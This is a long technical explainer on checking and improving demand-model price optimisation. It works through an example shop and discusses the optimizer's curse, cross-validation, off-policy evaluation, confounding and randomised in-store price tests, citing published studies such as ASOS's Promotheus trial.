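The analyst can begin by counting the proposed prices that lie outside their observed ranges or exactly at a limit on the search. When many prices are at an upper limit, as seven out of eight are in Zhu and Burer's avocado example, the demand model isn't holding prices down.

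This count identifies prices that need more evidence, but it can't separate good prices from bad ones. In the running example, it flags the cap of 3.00, which is the proposed price under both the double-log curve and the tree. It also flags 2.00, the best price, because the shop has never charged it. The count misses new combinations of prices that the shop has charged before.

To check whether a proposed price list is unlike any in the sales history, the analyst measures its distance from the nearest past list, for example by adding up the absolute price differences across products. This distance means little until it is compared with the distances between past lists. Suppose a shop has always sold two lagers at the same price, and has moved that price evenly between 1.40 and 1.60 over a hundred weeks. Each past list is then about 0.004 from its nearest neighbour. A proposal of 1.60 for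 one lager and 1.40 for the other is 0.20 from every past list, fifty times as far.

The distance from a proposed price list to the nearest past one is a crude measure, since a large change to a slow-selling product counts as much as one to a bestseller. The nearest past list may also come from Christmas week, so the analyst should search among weeks in the same season. If the shop keeps returning to the same reference prices, most past lists exactly match another week's, and almost any new list looks unusual. It is then fairer to compare the new list's distance with the distances for weeks in which the shop introduced a new price.

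### Other functional forms and resampled weeks

The next check is to refit the model with other functional forms, then use each fitted form to predict what the shop would earn at the prices the other forms propose. The table shows the results for the running example, in which the shop currently earns 75 a week at a price of 1.50.

| Price | Linear | Exponential | Double-log | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
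| 1.70 | 91 | 92 | 93 | 98 |
| 2.00 | 100 | 107 | 113 | 140 |
| 2.50 | 75 | 116 | 135 | 210 |
| 3.00 | 0 | 110 | 150 | 280 |

All four models predict a substantial gain at 1.70 and at 2.00. At 3.00 their predictions range from 0 to 280, so a retailer who charged that price would be relying on one functional form being right. But the agreement at the lower prices is weaker evidence than the disagreement at 3.00. The models all estimate their slope from the same weeks, so confounding would bias them all, and none accounts for a neighbouring shop that charges 1.65.

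Refitting the model to bootstrap samples, as Inokuma and colleagues do to set price bounds, shows how much the proposed price depends on chance variation in sales. With a cap of 3.00, the refits in the running example would give approximately these results:

| Model | Middle 95% of proposed prices | Refits that reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.75 to 2.70 | 1% |
| Exponential | 1.99 to 3.00 | 17% |
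| Double-log | 2.96 to 3.00 | 97% |
| Tree | 3.00 | 100% |

The two models that propose the worst prices also propose the most stable prices across refits. A wide spread is a good reason to distrust a price, but a narrow spread may only mean that every refit hits the same limit.

### Gains from past price changes

The retailer can also check how well the model would have predicted the gains from past price changes. For each past change in a product's usual price, the analyst fits the model to the weeks before the change, predicts the gain in profit and compares it with the actual gain. If past gains averaged half their predictions, the new prediction probably needs to be cut by about half too. Ito and colleagues cite a common practice among investors of halving the estimated performance of a trading strategy without making such a comparison.

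In the running example, raising the price from 1.40 to 1.60 increased weekly profit by 20, or 10 for each 0.10. The tree predicts a further 14 for each 0.10 up to 3.00, so it fails a check against the sales history because no past increase raised profit that much. The double-log curve passes because it predicts less than 5 for each 0.10, but the shop would actually earn nothing at 3.00. The proposed increase is seven times as large as the whole observed range, and small past changes are poor evidence about a change of that size.

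A single past price change is also weak evidence. With ten weeks of data on either side of a move from 1.50 to 1.60, the standard error of the measured gain is about 3.7, and the true gain is 9. The analyst needs many price changes, and has to account for the fact that managers may have raised prices when they expected good sales.

### Withholding weeks by price

Analysts usually judge a demand model by its accuracy on withheld weeks. In a real shop those weeks have the old prices, so a model's low errors there are little evidence of its accuracy at new prices. Ito and Fujimaki suggest that prediction errors should be below about 20 per cent in a setting like their simulation, which is reasonable there because their simulated history contained every candidate price many times.

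Loh, Khandelwal and colleagues (2022), in *Promotheus*, describe how the online fashion retailer ASOS dealt with this problem when setting discounts. They withheld the latest five weeks of data, fitted the model to earlier data and tested it on the withheld weeks, then moved back five weeks and repeated the test, ten times in all. Their best model's absolute errors added up to about 53 per cent of sales. They tabulated the errors by product group and depth of discount, and allowed the optimiser to use only discounts with errors below 55 per cent. For one group, the error was 84 per cent at the shallowest discount in the table and 45 per cent at the next.

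Tabulating errors by price is much better than quoting one average, although 55 per cent is a lenient limit. A low error doesn't show that the model estimates the effect of price correctly. ASOS gave its deepest discounts to products that were selling badly, so a model given a product's recent sales can predict low sales at a deep discount even if its estimate of the discount's effect is wrong. The table also has no errors for discounts that ASOS never offered.

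A harder test is to fit the model without the weeks that had the highest prices, then predict sales in those weeks. If the optimiser proposes price cuts, the analyst withholds the weeks with the lowest prices instead. Gupta and Kamble's test on the gift shop was similar, since the third price usually lay outside the range of the other two.

Suppose the shop in the running example had spread its prices evenly from 1.20 to 1.80 over the hundred weeks. The analyst fits each model to the weeks with prices up to 1.60 and tests it on the 33 or so weeks with higher prices, when the shop sold 130 units on average. If the tree's last leaf covers prices from 1.50 to 1.60, the tree predicts 145 units, an overestimate of 15, which is more than three standard errors. The double-log curve predicts about 134. Its overestimate of 4 is smaller than its standard error of about 6, so the curve would usually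 pass the test.

With the actual history, the test can't distinguish the linear model from the double-log model. If the analyst fits the curves below 1.55 and tests them between 1.55 and 1.60, their predictions differ by about half a unit, while the comparison has a standard error of about five. Even on the wider history, passing the test shows only that a model can extrapolate from 1.60 to 1.80, which is much less than the distance to 3.00. The weeks with the highest prices may also be unusual in other ways. After the test, the analyst should refit the model to the whole history, because the withheld weeks are the most useful ones for predicting sales at high prices.

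### Valuing prices on separate data

A retailer also needs an estimate of what the optimised prices will earn. Because of the optimizer's curse, the optimiser's own figure is too high on average. Ito and colleagues correct this with a version of cross-validation, which chooses the prices and values them on separate data:

1. Divide the sales history into K parts.
2. Leave out one part, fit the demand model to the rest and find the optimal prices.
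3. Fit a second model to the part left out, and use it to predict the profit at those prices.
4. Repeat this for every part and average the K predictions.

The method assumes that predicted profit is a linear function of the model's coefficients and that the estimates of those coefficients are unbiased. The second model's errors are then independent of the prices it evaluates, so they average out to zero. A linear regression of sales on prices can meet both conditions, but a double-log model fails the first because the elasticity is an exponent.

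The next table applies the method to the linear model in the running example, with the weeks divided at random into two halves. The slope estimated from each half has a standard error of about 37. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each half gives a slope of either −63 or −137 with equal probability.

| Slope in one half | Price chosen | Value if the other half gives −63 | Value if the other half gives −137 | Average value | Realised profit |
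|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −63 | 2.44 | 131 | 31 | 81 | 81 |
| −137 | 1.80 | 105 | 87 | 96 | 96 |

For each price, the cross-validated estimates average to the realised profit, which removes the upward bias. But the overall average is 88, while a price chosen with all hundred weeks would earn about 95. The average is lower because cross-validation correctly values prices chosen with half the data, which are worse than the prices the retailer will use.

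Ordinary cross-validation reduces this pessimism by leaving out one observation at a time, but here the part left out has to be large enough to fit a demand model. In a pricing simulation with 500 observations and up to 60 products, Ito and colleagues had to split the data in half, and the pessimism grew with the number of products.

A single estimate can also be far from the true value. A retailer has only one sales history and averages the values from its two halves. If both slopes are −63, the estimate is 131; if both are −137, it is 87; and if they differ, it is about 68.

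Splitting the data does not correct a wrong demand curve, because the two halves differ in noise but cover the same range of prices, and both fits use the same functional form. At the cap of 3.00, where the shop would earn nothing, the double-log curve fitted to the second half still estimates earnings of about 150, and the tree estimates 280.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* demonstrates this on a larger problem. It examines 55 papers in *Management Science* that report gains from data-driven decisions, and all but two calculated the gain with a predictive model. It then simulates assigning refugees to cities, using data built so that no assignment could beat a random one. A published method still reported employment gains of about 60 per cent, and a version with bootstrap samples also reported large, stable gains. Accurate models, randomised historical decisions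 and separate samples did not prevent the error. One cause is shrinkage, which distorts both models in the same way even when their samples are separate.

### The parameter-perturbation method

Ito and colleagues' second method avoids the pessimism by using the whole history to choose the prices. It measures how predicted profit changes when the coefficients become noisier.

Suppose every coefficient's error grew by one per cent. Since profit is linear in the coefficients, the model's error at the chosen price would also grow by one per cent. The optimiser might move to a slightly different price, but near a maximum that hardly changes predicted profit. The rate at which the highest predicted profit rises as the errors grow is therefore equal, on average, to the overestimate at the chosen price. The analyst estimates that rate and deducts it:

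1. Fit the model to all N weeks, optimise, and record the highest predicted profit, v₀.
2. Choose a small number h, and draw N/(1 + h)² weeks at random without replacement. A model fitted to this sample has errors about 1 + h times as large.
3. Optimise with that model and record its highest predicted profit. Repeat many times and call the average v̄.
4. Estimate realised profit as v₀ − (v̄ − v₀)/h.

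With h = 0.1 and a hundred weeks, each sample contains 83 weeks. The analyst can avoid refitting by adding random noise of the right size to the coefficients. The method requires the two assumptions for cross-validation, a unique optimal price list for almost all coefficients, and some technical conditions on the permitted prices.

The earlier pair of linear fits shows why the deduction works. With slopes of −74 and −126, the highest predicted profits average 104.1. If the slope errors were a tenth larger, the slopes would be −71.4 and −128.6, and the average would be about 0.93 higher. Dividing that increase by 0.1 gives a deduction of 9.3, which leaves 94.8, close to the average realised profit of 95.3.

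The correction is right only on average. The retailer with the slope of −126 expects 90 and will earn 98, but the correction lowers its estimate to about 86, which increases the error. A small h reduces bias but magnifies the random difference between v̄ and v₀.

In simulations with up to 60 products, the corrected estimate stayed close to realised profit while the uncorrected one increasingly overstated it. Ito and colleagues then applied the method to 50 beers at the Tokyo supermarket for one day in December 2014. Recorded gross profit was 106,348 yen. The optimiser predicted 490,502 yen, 361 per cent above the recorded figure, and the correction reduced this prediction to 124,477 yen, 17 per cent above the recorded figure.

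The corrected gain of 17 per cent is far more believable, but it comes from deducting 366,000 yen from a prediction nobody would have trusted. Only about 18,000 yen is left, so a five per cent error in the deduction could wipe out the gain or double it. Ito and colleagues name the lack of a confidence interval for the corrected figure as an important remaining problem. Nobody charged the proposed prices, either.

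### Later corrections

Retailers with thousands of products often have only a few useful observations for each. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) shows how badly cross-validation can perform with so little data. In its example, a planner chooses among 100 projects, of which 14 gain one unit each and 86 lose one. The planner has three noisy measurements of each project and accepts those whose average measurement is positive.

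| Method | Estimated value of the plan |
|---|---|
| Same data for choosing and valuing | 18.36 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | −1.86 |
| Correction of Gupta and colleagues | 2.95 |
| True value | 2.97 |

A planner who relied on cross-validation would accept nothing. The cross-validated estimate is almost exactly right for a planner with two measurements per project, whose plan is worth −1.87, but the actual planner has three. Gupta and colleagues also add noise to the estimates and measure how the best predicted value changes. Their correction requires unbiased estimates with known precision and roughly normal errors, and it works best when there are many uncertain quantities.

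*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) gives a formula for the correction that needs one optimisation instead of many and remains valid when the assumed probability distribution is wrong. For each observation, the analyst calculates how far it moved the fitted coefficients and how much that movement improved the decision's result on the same observation, then multiplies the two. The correction is the average of these products divided by the number of observations.

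That last property would be valuable in pricing, but it depends on knowing what any decision would have earned in each past period. A newsagent who knows how many papers customers wanted yesterday can calculate the profit from any order size, but a shop that charged 1.50 yesterday doesn't know how much it would have sold at 2.00. Albert and colleagues make the same distinction between pricing and problems where the unknown quantity can be observed afterwards. In pricing, the demand model has to estimate the missing sales, so its errors affect the calculated profits.

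### Off-policy evaluation

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates what one decision rule would earn from records collected under another. Its basic form, *inverse propensity weighting*, needs no demand model. If the shop chose its weekly prices at random and charged price p with probability q(p), the estimate for p is

(1/N) · Σ profitᵢ / q(p),

where the sum covers only the weeks in which the shop charged p.

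Suppose the shop had charged 1.60 with a probability of one quarter in each of a hundred weeks. We could then estimate the profit at that price without assuming a shape for the demand curve. About 25 weeks would have that price. Counting the profit from each of them four times and dividing the total by 100 would give an estimate that averages 84, the true profit. Its standard error would be about 15, mainly because the number of weeks at 1.60 varies by chance. Averaging the profit over the actual number of weeks at 1.60 would reduce the standard error to about 2.

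At a price of 2.00, the sum has no terms and q(p) is zero, so the data give no estimate. Smoothing over nearby prices would still be extrapolation, because the nearest price in the sales history is 1.60. Guan and Mišić avoided this problem on the orange juice data by restricting each method to price lists that the store had already used.

A proposed price list covering many products rarely matches one in the sales history. If a shop tossed a coin each day to set each of fifty beers at its regular or promotional price, there would be about 10¹⁵ equally likely lists, and the chance of finding a particular one in three years of daily records would be about one in a trillion. Most shops don't set prices at random, so the analyst also has to estimate the probability of each list from the data and assume that the record includes everything that affects both price and sales.

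*Doubly robust* evaluation combines weighting with a demand model. It starts from the model's predicted profit at the new price and adds the weighted average error in the weeks that had that price. If the model predicts 95 at 1.60 but those weeks averaged 84, the correction lowers the estimate to about 84. No weeks had a price of 3.00, so the double-log curve's prediction of 150 at that price would remain uncorrected.

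Even where past prices match, the analyst must withhold from the optimiser the weeks used for valuation. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* chooses the rule on training data and applies the weights to withheld outcomes. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that withholding data only from the predictive model isn't enough when choosing a fixed number of recipients for a treatment. The optimiser had picked recipients whose recorded results were lucky. Because the model was fitted without those results, the luck remained in its errors, which the doubly robust correction then added to the estimate.

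When prices have varied enough, an analyst can test a pricing rule directly. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (2016) compares a rule's estimated profit with the best achievable, without assuming a shape for the demand curve. On data from an online car lender, prices chosen using good predictive models often performed well, though with limits. Methods that accounted for how the lender had set its past prices often did well enough too. The test needs sales near the prices it compares, so the shop in the running example would have to charge something close to 2.00 before using the test to judge that price.

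## Testing new prices in stores and refitting the model

The shop has to charge 2.00 to find out what that price earns. If managers introduce a new price only when trade is good, it will look better than it is. The sales history already contains errors of this kind, but a retailer can keep them out of the new data by assigning new prices to stores and weeks at random, or nearly so.

### Confounding in the sales history

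Managers often change prices for reasons that also affect sales. Suppose the shop in the running example had charged 1.60 in busy weeks and 1.40 in quiet ones. At any given price, it sells 10 units more than average in a busy week and 10 fewer in a quiet one, so it would have sold 150 units a week at both prices. A regression of sales on price would give a slope of zero, and the optimiser would set the highest price allowed.

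Discounts on slow-selling stock, like those that Loh and colleagues describe at ASOS, cause the same error when a model compares products.

Confounding can also make customers look more sensitive to price than they are. If the shop had instead charged 1.40 in busy weeks, perhaps because it advertised its discounts, it would have sold 170 units at 1.40 and 130 at 1.60. The fitted slope would be −200 instead of −100. The optimiser would return a price of 1.63, at which the shop earns 86 a week instead of the maximum of 100.

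In *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization*, Bertsimas and Kallus define the *confounding error* at a price as the difference between average sales in the weeks when the shop charged that price and what average sales would be if it charged that price every week. When a coin toss sets the price, the weeks at each price are alike on average, so the error is zero. An analyst can't detect confounding from a regression's residuals, because least squares makes them uncorrelated with price even when the true disturbances are correlated with it.

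### Two models of hoodie sales

Bertsimas and Kallus illustrate the problem with an invented sales record for a campus shop. The shop buys a hoodie for $19 and has sold it for $20 on half the days and $28 on the other half. Two consultants, Alice and Bob, each build a demand model that reproduces the record exactly.

| Price | Alice: units a day | Alice: daily profit | Bob: units a day | Bob: daily profit |
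|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1.11 | $1.11 | 1.07 | $1.07 |
| $28 | 0.11 | $1.00 | 0.15 | $1.36 |

Alice uses the average sales recorded at each price and recommends $20, while Bob recommends $28. Both models are consistent with the same straight-line regression, so neither more days of the same sales record nor a different functional form would show which recommendation is better.

The missing fact is when the shop charged each price. Suppose there is a home game on one day in fifteen. On game days the shop sells two hoodies at $20 or one at $28. On ordinary days it sells one at $20, but at $28 it sells one only about every eleventh day. If the shop charged $20 on five out of six game days, the days at $28 included unusually few games, so sales at $28 looked worse than they would be on a typical mix of days. Weighting game days and ordinary days by how often they really occur gives expected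 sales at $28 of

(1/15) · 1 + (14/15) · (1/11) = 0.15,

which is Bob's figure. If the shop had set its prices without regard to games, Alice would be right.

### Correcting for recorded causes

An analyst who has recorded everything that influenced both price and sales can correct for it. Bertsimas and Kallus did this with their data from the online car lender, where the interest rate plays the part of the price:

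1. Predict the interest rate from the customer's credit score, the size and length of the loan, and other recorded features.
2. For each past offer, calculate how likely the actual rate was, given those features. This is its *propensity score*.
3. Fit a model that predicts whether a customer accepts the loan from the rate and the score.
4. For each candidate rate, recalculate the scores, average the predicted acceptance over all customers, and choose the rate with the highest profit.

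They divided the customers into 16 segments and compared this method with two models that predicted acceptance from the rate alone. The logistic regression gave rates detectably worse than the best in 9 segments, and the more flexible regression did so in 13. The corrected method's rates were detectably worse in only 2. They estimated that it recovered 36 per cent of the profit lost with the logistic regression and 70 per cent of the profit lost with the flexible one.

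The lender never offered the proposed rates, so these percentages are reliable only if the recorded features include everything that mattered. A supermarket is less likely to meet that condition than a lender that sets its rates from an application form. Shop managers may change prices because of the weather, a rival's offer or stock that is about to spoil, without recording the reason.

Bertsimas and Kallus also argue that a wrong model can still choose a good price. In 7 of the 16 segments, their test could not tell the simple logistic regression's rate from the best one. They prove a guarantee for the case where true demand is a downward-sloping line and the confounding error never exceeds a share γ of the sales the shop would make at cost price. Profit is then at least

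1 − 4γ − 4γ^(3/2) − γ²

of the best possible. With γ at 5 per cent the guarantee is about 75 per cent of the best profit, and it reaches zero at about 17 per cent.

The shop in the running example would sell 200 units at cost price, so the confounding error of 10 units in its busy weeks is 5 per cent of that. The guarantee fails here because it requires the error to stay that small at every price the optimiser can choose, and the flat line fitted to the busy and quiet weeks is wrong by 10 units at 1.60 and by 150 units at 3.00.

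Confounding does less harm when it makes the fitted curve too steep than when it makes it too shallow. If strong demand coincides with low prices and both are normally distributed, Bertsimas and Kallus's formula guarantees the shop in the example at least 44 per cent of the best profit, however strong the confounding. The optimiser never sets a price below 1.25, halfway between the unit cost and the average past price. No minimum profit is guaranteed when the curve is too shallow. In one of their simulations, the best price was 2.50, but the biased model chose 4.33, where true profit was zero.

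### Random prices in a grocery chain

Bray, Stamatopoulos and Sanders (2024), in *Observational price variation in scanner data does not reproduce experimental price elasticities*, tested whether statistical corrections are good enough for groceries. A Midwestern chain charged 389,890 random prices for 409 products in 82 stores over 35 weeks, and the researchers compared the results with ordinary price changes in 34 other stores. The average elasticity was −0.34 for the random prices and −1.97 for the ordinary price changes.

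They tried most of the standard remedies, but none closed the gap. They controlled for promotions, looked only at changes in the base price, and allowed for longer-term effects. They also used *instruments*, which isolate the price changes caused by something unrelated to demand, such as a change in the wholesale price.

If the experimental figure is right, many retailers' demand models greatly overstate how sensitive shoppers are to price. The figure agrees with the earlier price experiment at Dominick's, which also found inelastic demand. But two evaluators have criticised the 2026 version of Bray and colleagues' paper. Roemheld objects that the experimental elasticities imply profit opportunities far larger than the industry's actual margins. The other evaluator, who is anonymous, suggests that part of the gap may come from the assumed shape of the demand curve rather than biased data.

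If every store stocked every product, each price lasted only about three weeks on average, which may be too short for shoppers to notice that a shop has become expensive and go elsewhere. Randomising prices also doesn't prevent extrapolation errors, because the estimated elasticity is good evidence only near the prices in the experiment. A retailer who put an elasticity of −0.34 into a double-log model would still get no finite best price.

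### How large a test needs to be

Suppose a chain of similar shops wants to know whether demand in the running example follows the linear or the exponential curve. The next table shows how many *store-weeks* (one store charging the test price for one week) the chain needs before the two predictions differ by two standard errors, assuming it knows both curves exactly.

| Test price | Units, linear | Units, exponential | Store-weeks needed | Weekly profit, linear | Weekly profit, exponential |
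|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70 | 130 | 131.3 | 553 | 91 | 92 |
| 1.80 | 120 | 122.8 | 115 | 96 | 98 |
| 2.00 | 100 | 107.5 | 17 | 100 | 107 |
| 2.20 | 80 | 94.1 | 5 | 96 | 113 |
| 2.50 | 50 | 77.0 | 2 | 75 | 116 |

Testing a higher price takes far fewer store-weeks, because the two curves' predictions diverge quickly as the price rises. If either curve is right, the shop loses no money by testing, since it would make at least its current 75 a week at every price in the table.

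But the chain doesn't know the curves exactly. With a hundred weeks of history, the linear model's prediction at 2.20 has a standard error of about 18 units, more than the 14 units between the curves. Low sales at 2.20 could therefore mean a straight line or a steeper exponential curve. To measure curvature directly, the chain can charge 1.50, 2.00 and 2.50 at the same time in different stores, with half the stores at the middle price. This test takes about 100 store-weeks. If the chain won't go above 2.20 and uses 1.50, 1.85 and 2.20 instead, the test takes about 340.

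Finding out which of two prices earns more takes much less data than finding the shape of the curve. The shop earns 25 a week more at 2.00 than at 1.50, and two store-weeks at each price are enough for that difference to reach two standard errors. These numbers are minimums, because when the true difference is exactly two standard errors, the measured difference will fall below two standard errors about half the time. A chain that wants an 80 per cent chance of a clear result needs about twice as many store-weeks, and more if its stores differ from one another.

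The danger in a test is that demand may match neither curve. If a neighbouring shop charges 1.65 and takes all the customers, each store-week above that price loses 75. Five store-weeks at 2.20 would lose 375, while 115 store-weeks at 1.80 would lose 8,625, though any manager would stop the test after a week without sales. The smaller step does better when the error is less extreme. If the true slope is −152, two standard errors steeper than −100, the shop earns 84 a week at 1.80 but only 52 at 2.20. Shoppers put off by a high test price may also do the rest of their shopping elsewhere, so the chain should compare profit from whole baskets as well as from the product.

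### Assigning stores and weeks

Random assignment works best when the chain fixes the whole schedule in advance, because a manager who can postpone a price rise until sales improve will confound price with demand again. The chain can choose the test stores at random, keep the old price in the other stores for the same weeks, and then swap the two groups. Comparing stores in the same weeks removes the effect of the season, and swapping the groups removes the effect of lasting differences between stores.

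Each test price has to last long enough for customers to respond fully and for any stocking up to pass. Stores close together can also distort each other's results, because customers who see a high price in one may walk to the other. The chain can avoid this by setting the same test price in all its stores in a town.

Setting test prices by store also means that every shopper in a store pays the same price. An online retailer can get results faster by randomising prices across customers, but this can seem as unfair as random price lists. Rules on advertised discounts and personalised prices differ between countries, so the retailer has to check them before the test.

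### Moving the price limit outward

A chain that doesn't want to jump to 2.20 can raise the upper bound on the optimiser's prices in steps. It tests a price slightly above the current bound in a few randomly chosen stores. If profit rises, it adds the new sales to the data, refits the model and moves the bound to the tested price. The table shows steps of 0.20 in the running example and the number of store-weeks needed at each of the two prices for the difference in profit to reach two standard errors.

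| Step | Change in weekly profit | Store-weeks at each price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.60 to 1.80 | +12 | 7 |
| 1.80 to 2.00 | +4 | 93 |
| 2.00 to 2.20 | −4 | 138 |

The first step needs only a small test and captures most of the available gain. Because profit is nearly flat around its peak, later steps need much larger tests, but a chain also loses little by stopping early. A single shop would need 93 weeks of testing to gain 4 a week, which is hardly worthwhile, but a chain of a hundred shops could run the same test in two weeks and gain 400 a week.

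### When the optimiser's prices become the data

Many retailers refit their demand models regularly. Once the optimiser sets the prices, the new sales data cover only the prices it chose, which can stop the model from learning about demand at other prices.

One reason is that prices stop varying. Suppose the retailer believes that the slope of demand is −150 and charges 1.80, which is the best price if the demand line has that slope and passes through sales of 120 units at 1.80. The shop does sell 120 units on average, so the forecast is right and the retailer sees no reason to change the price, although 2.00 would earn 4 a week more. With a believed slope of −43, the same thing happens at 2.40, where the shop earns only 84 a week. For every price between the unit cost and the choke price, there is some believed slope that makes the price look best and correctly predicts average sales at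 it. Data from older weeks at other prices still move the estimate towards the true slope, but only while the retailer keeps those weeks in the dataset.

The optimiser's prices can also become correlated with the model's errors. Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2019), in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, study a seller who adjusts prices to current conditions using a model with the wrong form. Suppose lager sales jump on the hottest days, but the model assumes that they rise steadily with temperature. The model's error and the price then both depend on temperature, so a regression can attribute part of the error to the price, even if the retailer has recorded the temperature perfectly. In their simulations, when the seller simply refitted and reoptimised, the estimates moved away from the correct values over time.

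### Random price shocks

Nambiar and colleagues' remedy is to add a small random amount to every price the optimiser proposes. In each period, their algorithm does the following:

1. Calculate the best price under the current model, and keep it far enough inside the allowed range to leave room for the shock.
2. Toss a coin, and add or subtract an amount δ. The amount shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4), where t is the number of the period, so by period 10,000 it is a tenth of its original size.
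3. After observing sales, estimate the slope of demand from the shocks alone, as the sum of shock × sales divided by the sum of the squared shocks.
4. Hold that slope fixed and refit the rest of the model to all the data.

The shock in step 3 is an instrumental variable that the retailer creates itself. It works because the coin toss is independent of the weather, the proposed price and the model's error. Other influences on sales are equally likely to coincide with a shock in either direction, so on average only the effect of price remains.

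The shocks cost little near the best price. In the running example, a shock of 0.10 around a price of 2.00 reduces profit by 1 a week. Noise is a bigger problem. Around a price of 1.50, where the shop sells 150 units, a hundred store-weeks with shocks of 0.10 would give the slope a standard error of about 150 under the unadjusted formula, because it multiplies any chance surplus of upward shocks by the whole level of sales. Subtracting a good forecast, made before the coin toss, from each week's sales would cut the standard error to about 15 without introducing bias.

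For shops with a price ladder, Nambiar and colleagues propose moving the price one step up or down in some periods. The share of periods with such a move shrinks over time, to about one in ten by period 1,000.

They prove that the seller's average loss per period, compared with the best linear model, shrinks towards zero, though a better model could still earn more. The proof also assumes that the effect of price is linear and the same under all conditions, so the shocks protect against a wrong model of the weather but not against a wrong demand curve. In their simulations with a single source of misspecification, the shocks beat the alternatives only after about 1,000 periods, equivalent to 19 years of weekly prices in one shop or 20 weeks in a chain of fifty similar shops. In another simulation, based on three years of data from a department store chain, the algorithm earned 8 to 20 per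 cent more revenue than methods that ignored the correlation. A demand model simulated the customers, so the gain isn't a field result.

### Refitting a straight line

A seller can correct a wrong demand curve by refitting it repeatedly if they measure the slope again near each new price, as in Besbes and Zeevi's two-price procedure. The next table shows the prices this procedure would produce in the running example, with a cap of 3.00 and no noise.

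| True demand | Start | Refit 1 | Refit 2 | Refit 3 | Best price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Exponential | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.38 | 2.50 |
| Double-log | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The first refit leads to a price of 2.00 for all three curves because they have the same level and slope at 1.50. Near 2.00 their slopes are −100, −72 and −56, so the curves can be distinguished in the second refit.

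Besbes and Zeevi's proof that the price converges to the best one needs several conditions:

- The seller fits both the level and the slope of the line, using only the latest stage of sales.
- The stages get longer, and the gap between the two prices shrinks slowly enough for the slope estimate to keep improving.
- Demand at a given price stays the same over time, and the best price lies inside the allowed range.
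- The demand curve doesn't bend too sharply: D · |D″| must be less than 2 · (D′)² at every allowed price, where D″ measures the curvature.

Exponential curves always meet the last condition, and double-log curves meet it when the elasticity is more negative than −1. With an elasticity of exactly −1, as in the table, the procedure still raises the price towards the cap, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

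Fitting the demand line to all past sales can keep the price away from its best level. In one of Besbes and Zeevi's simulations, demand was exponential, the best price was 2.00 and the seller started at 4.50. After 10,000 periods, the price was most often near 2.75 when the seller used all past sales. When the seller used only the latest sales, the price centred on 2.00 but varied more. Using all the data isn't always harmful. In other simulations, which started from a different price, sellers who did so earned 80 to 97 per cent of the best possible revenue after 1,000 periods when true demand was exponential or logit, and 87 to 95 per cent when it was linear. Giving recent weeks more weight would be a compromise, but Besbes and Zeevi leave its properties as an open question.

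Supermarkets are most likely to break the condition that demand is stable. A shop that charges 1.95 in June and 2.05 in July will mistake the effect of the season for the effect of the price. A chain can avoid this by charging the two prices in the same weeks in randomly chosen stores, but the accuracy is modest. With 100 store-weeks at each price, the slope has a standard error of about 21 if the prices are 0.10 apart and about 11 if they are 0.20 apart.

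### Learning from other stores and from forecasts

Testing every product in every store would take too long, so chains want to apply what they learn in one store to others. Gupta and Kamble show how to do this when stores with different customers have charged different prices. For their method to work, each store must have charged at least two prices that are unrelated to chance fluctuations in its sales, for example because the chain fixed them in advance. A store's average price level may still depend on its customers.

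One method trains a model on many stores to predict each store's demand line. The model's input includes every price the store charged, because a manager's choice of prices carries information about local demand. Training hides the sales at two of those prices and then checks the prediction at one of them, chosen at random. The input doesn't indicate which price will be checked, so the model has to get the whole line right. If the input included that information, the model could fit sales at that price with a line of any slope.

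On simulated data with strong confounding, the method beat ordinary pooling and standard transfer methods. When confounding was weak, a standard method sometimes estimated the level of demand better. On real retail data, the method improved predictions at withheld prices, but Gupta and Kamble didn't use it to set prices in stores. It also assumes that demand in each store changes linearly with price, so it shares the linear model's weakness far from the tested prices.

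Retailers also have forecasts from older models. *The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (Ao, Jiang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) examines when a seller with limited stock and linear demand should let such forecasts influence its prices. A seller with a reliable estimate of sales at one price can build its prices around that estimate and learn faster, but it should do so only if the historical data put a tight enough limit on the estimate's error. The limit has to be tighter for a longer selling season, because the seller has more time to learn from its own tests.

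A biased forecast can still make a price test more precise, because the analyst uses it only to explain chance variation in sales, never to propose a price. In the running example, a forecast whose correlation with the weekly scatter is 0.7 would remove about half the variance, so a test would need about half as many store-weeks. This holds even if the forecast is always 30 units too high, because a constant error cancels out when the analyst compares stores. Ao and colleagues add that a retailer should pay for such a forecast only if the expected gain in revenue exceeds its cost.

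### A field test of a complete pricing system

Most published pricing methods have been tested only in simulations, but Loh and colleagues ran a controlled online test at ASOS, comparing two automatic discounting systems with the decisions of experienced staff. The full system, Promotheus, which uses a demand model, improved profitability by 86 per cent over the manual strategy. Ithax, a simpler system with no demand model, improved it by 79 per cent.

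Ithax divides each product's stock by its weekly sales to get the number of weeks until it sells out. It gives deeper discounts to products with more weeks of stock, except those that hardly sell, and adjusts the cut-off points until the whole promotion meets the company's financial targets. Since this rule achieved most of the improvement, the test is much stronger evidence for consistent discounting than for the demand model. If both percentages use the same baseline, adding the model raised profitability by about 4 per cent.

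ASOS permanently keeps a random share of products on Ithax's prices to continue measuring what the demand model adds. Ithax's prices are confounded, but because products are assigned at random to Ithax's price or the model's, an analyst can use the difference between the two to estimate the effect of price without that bias.
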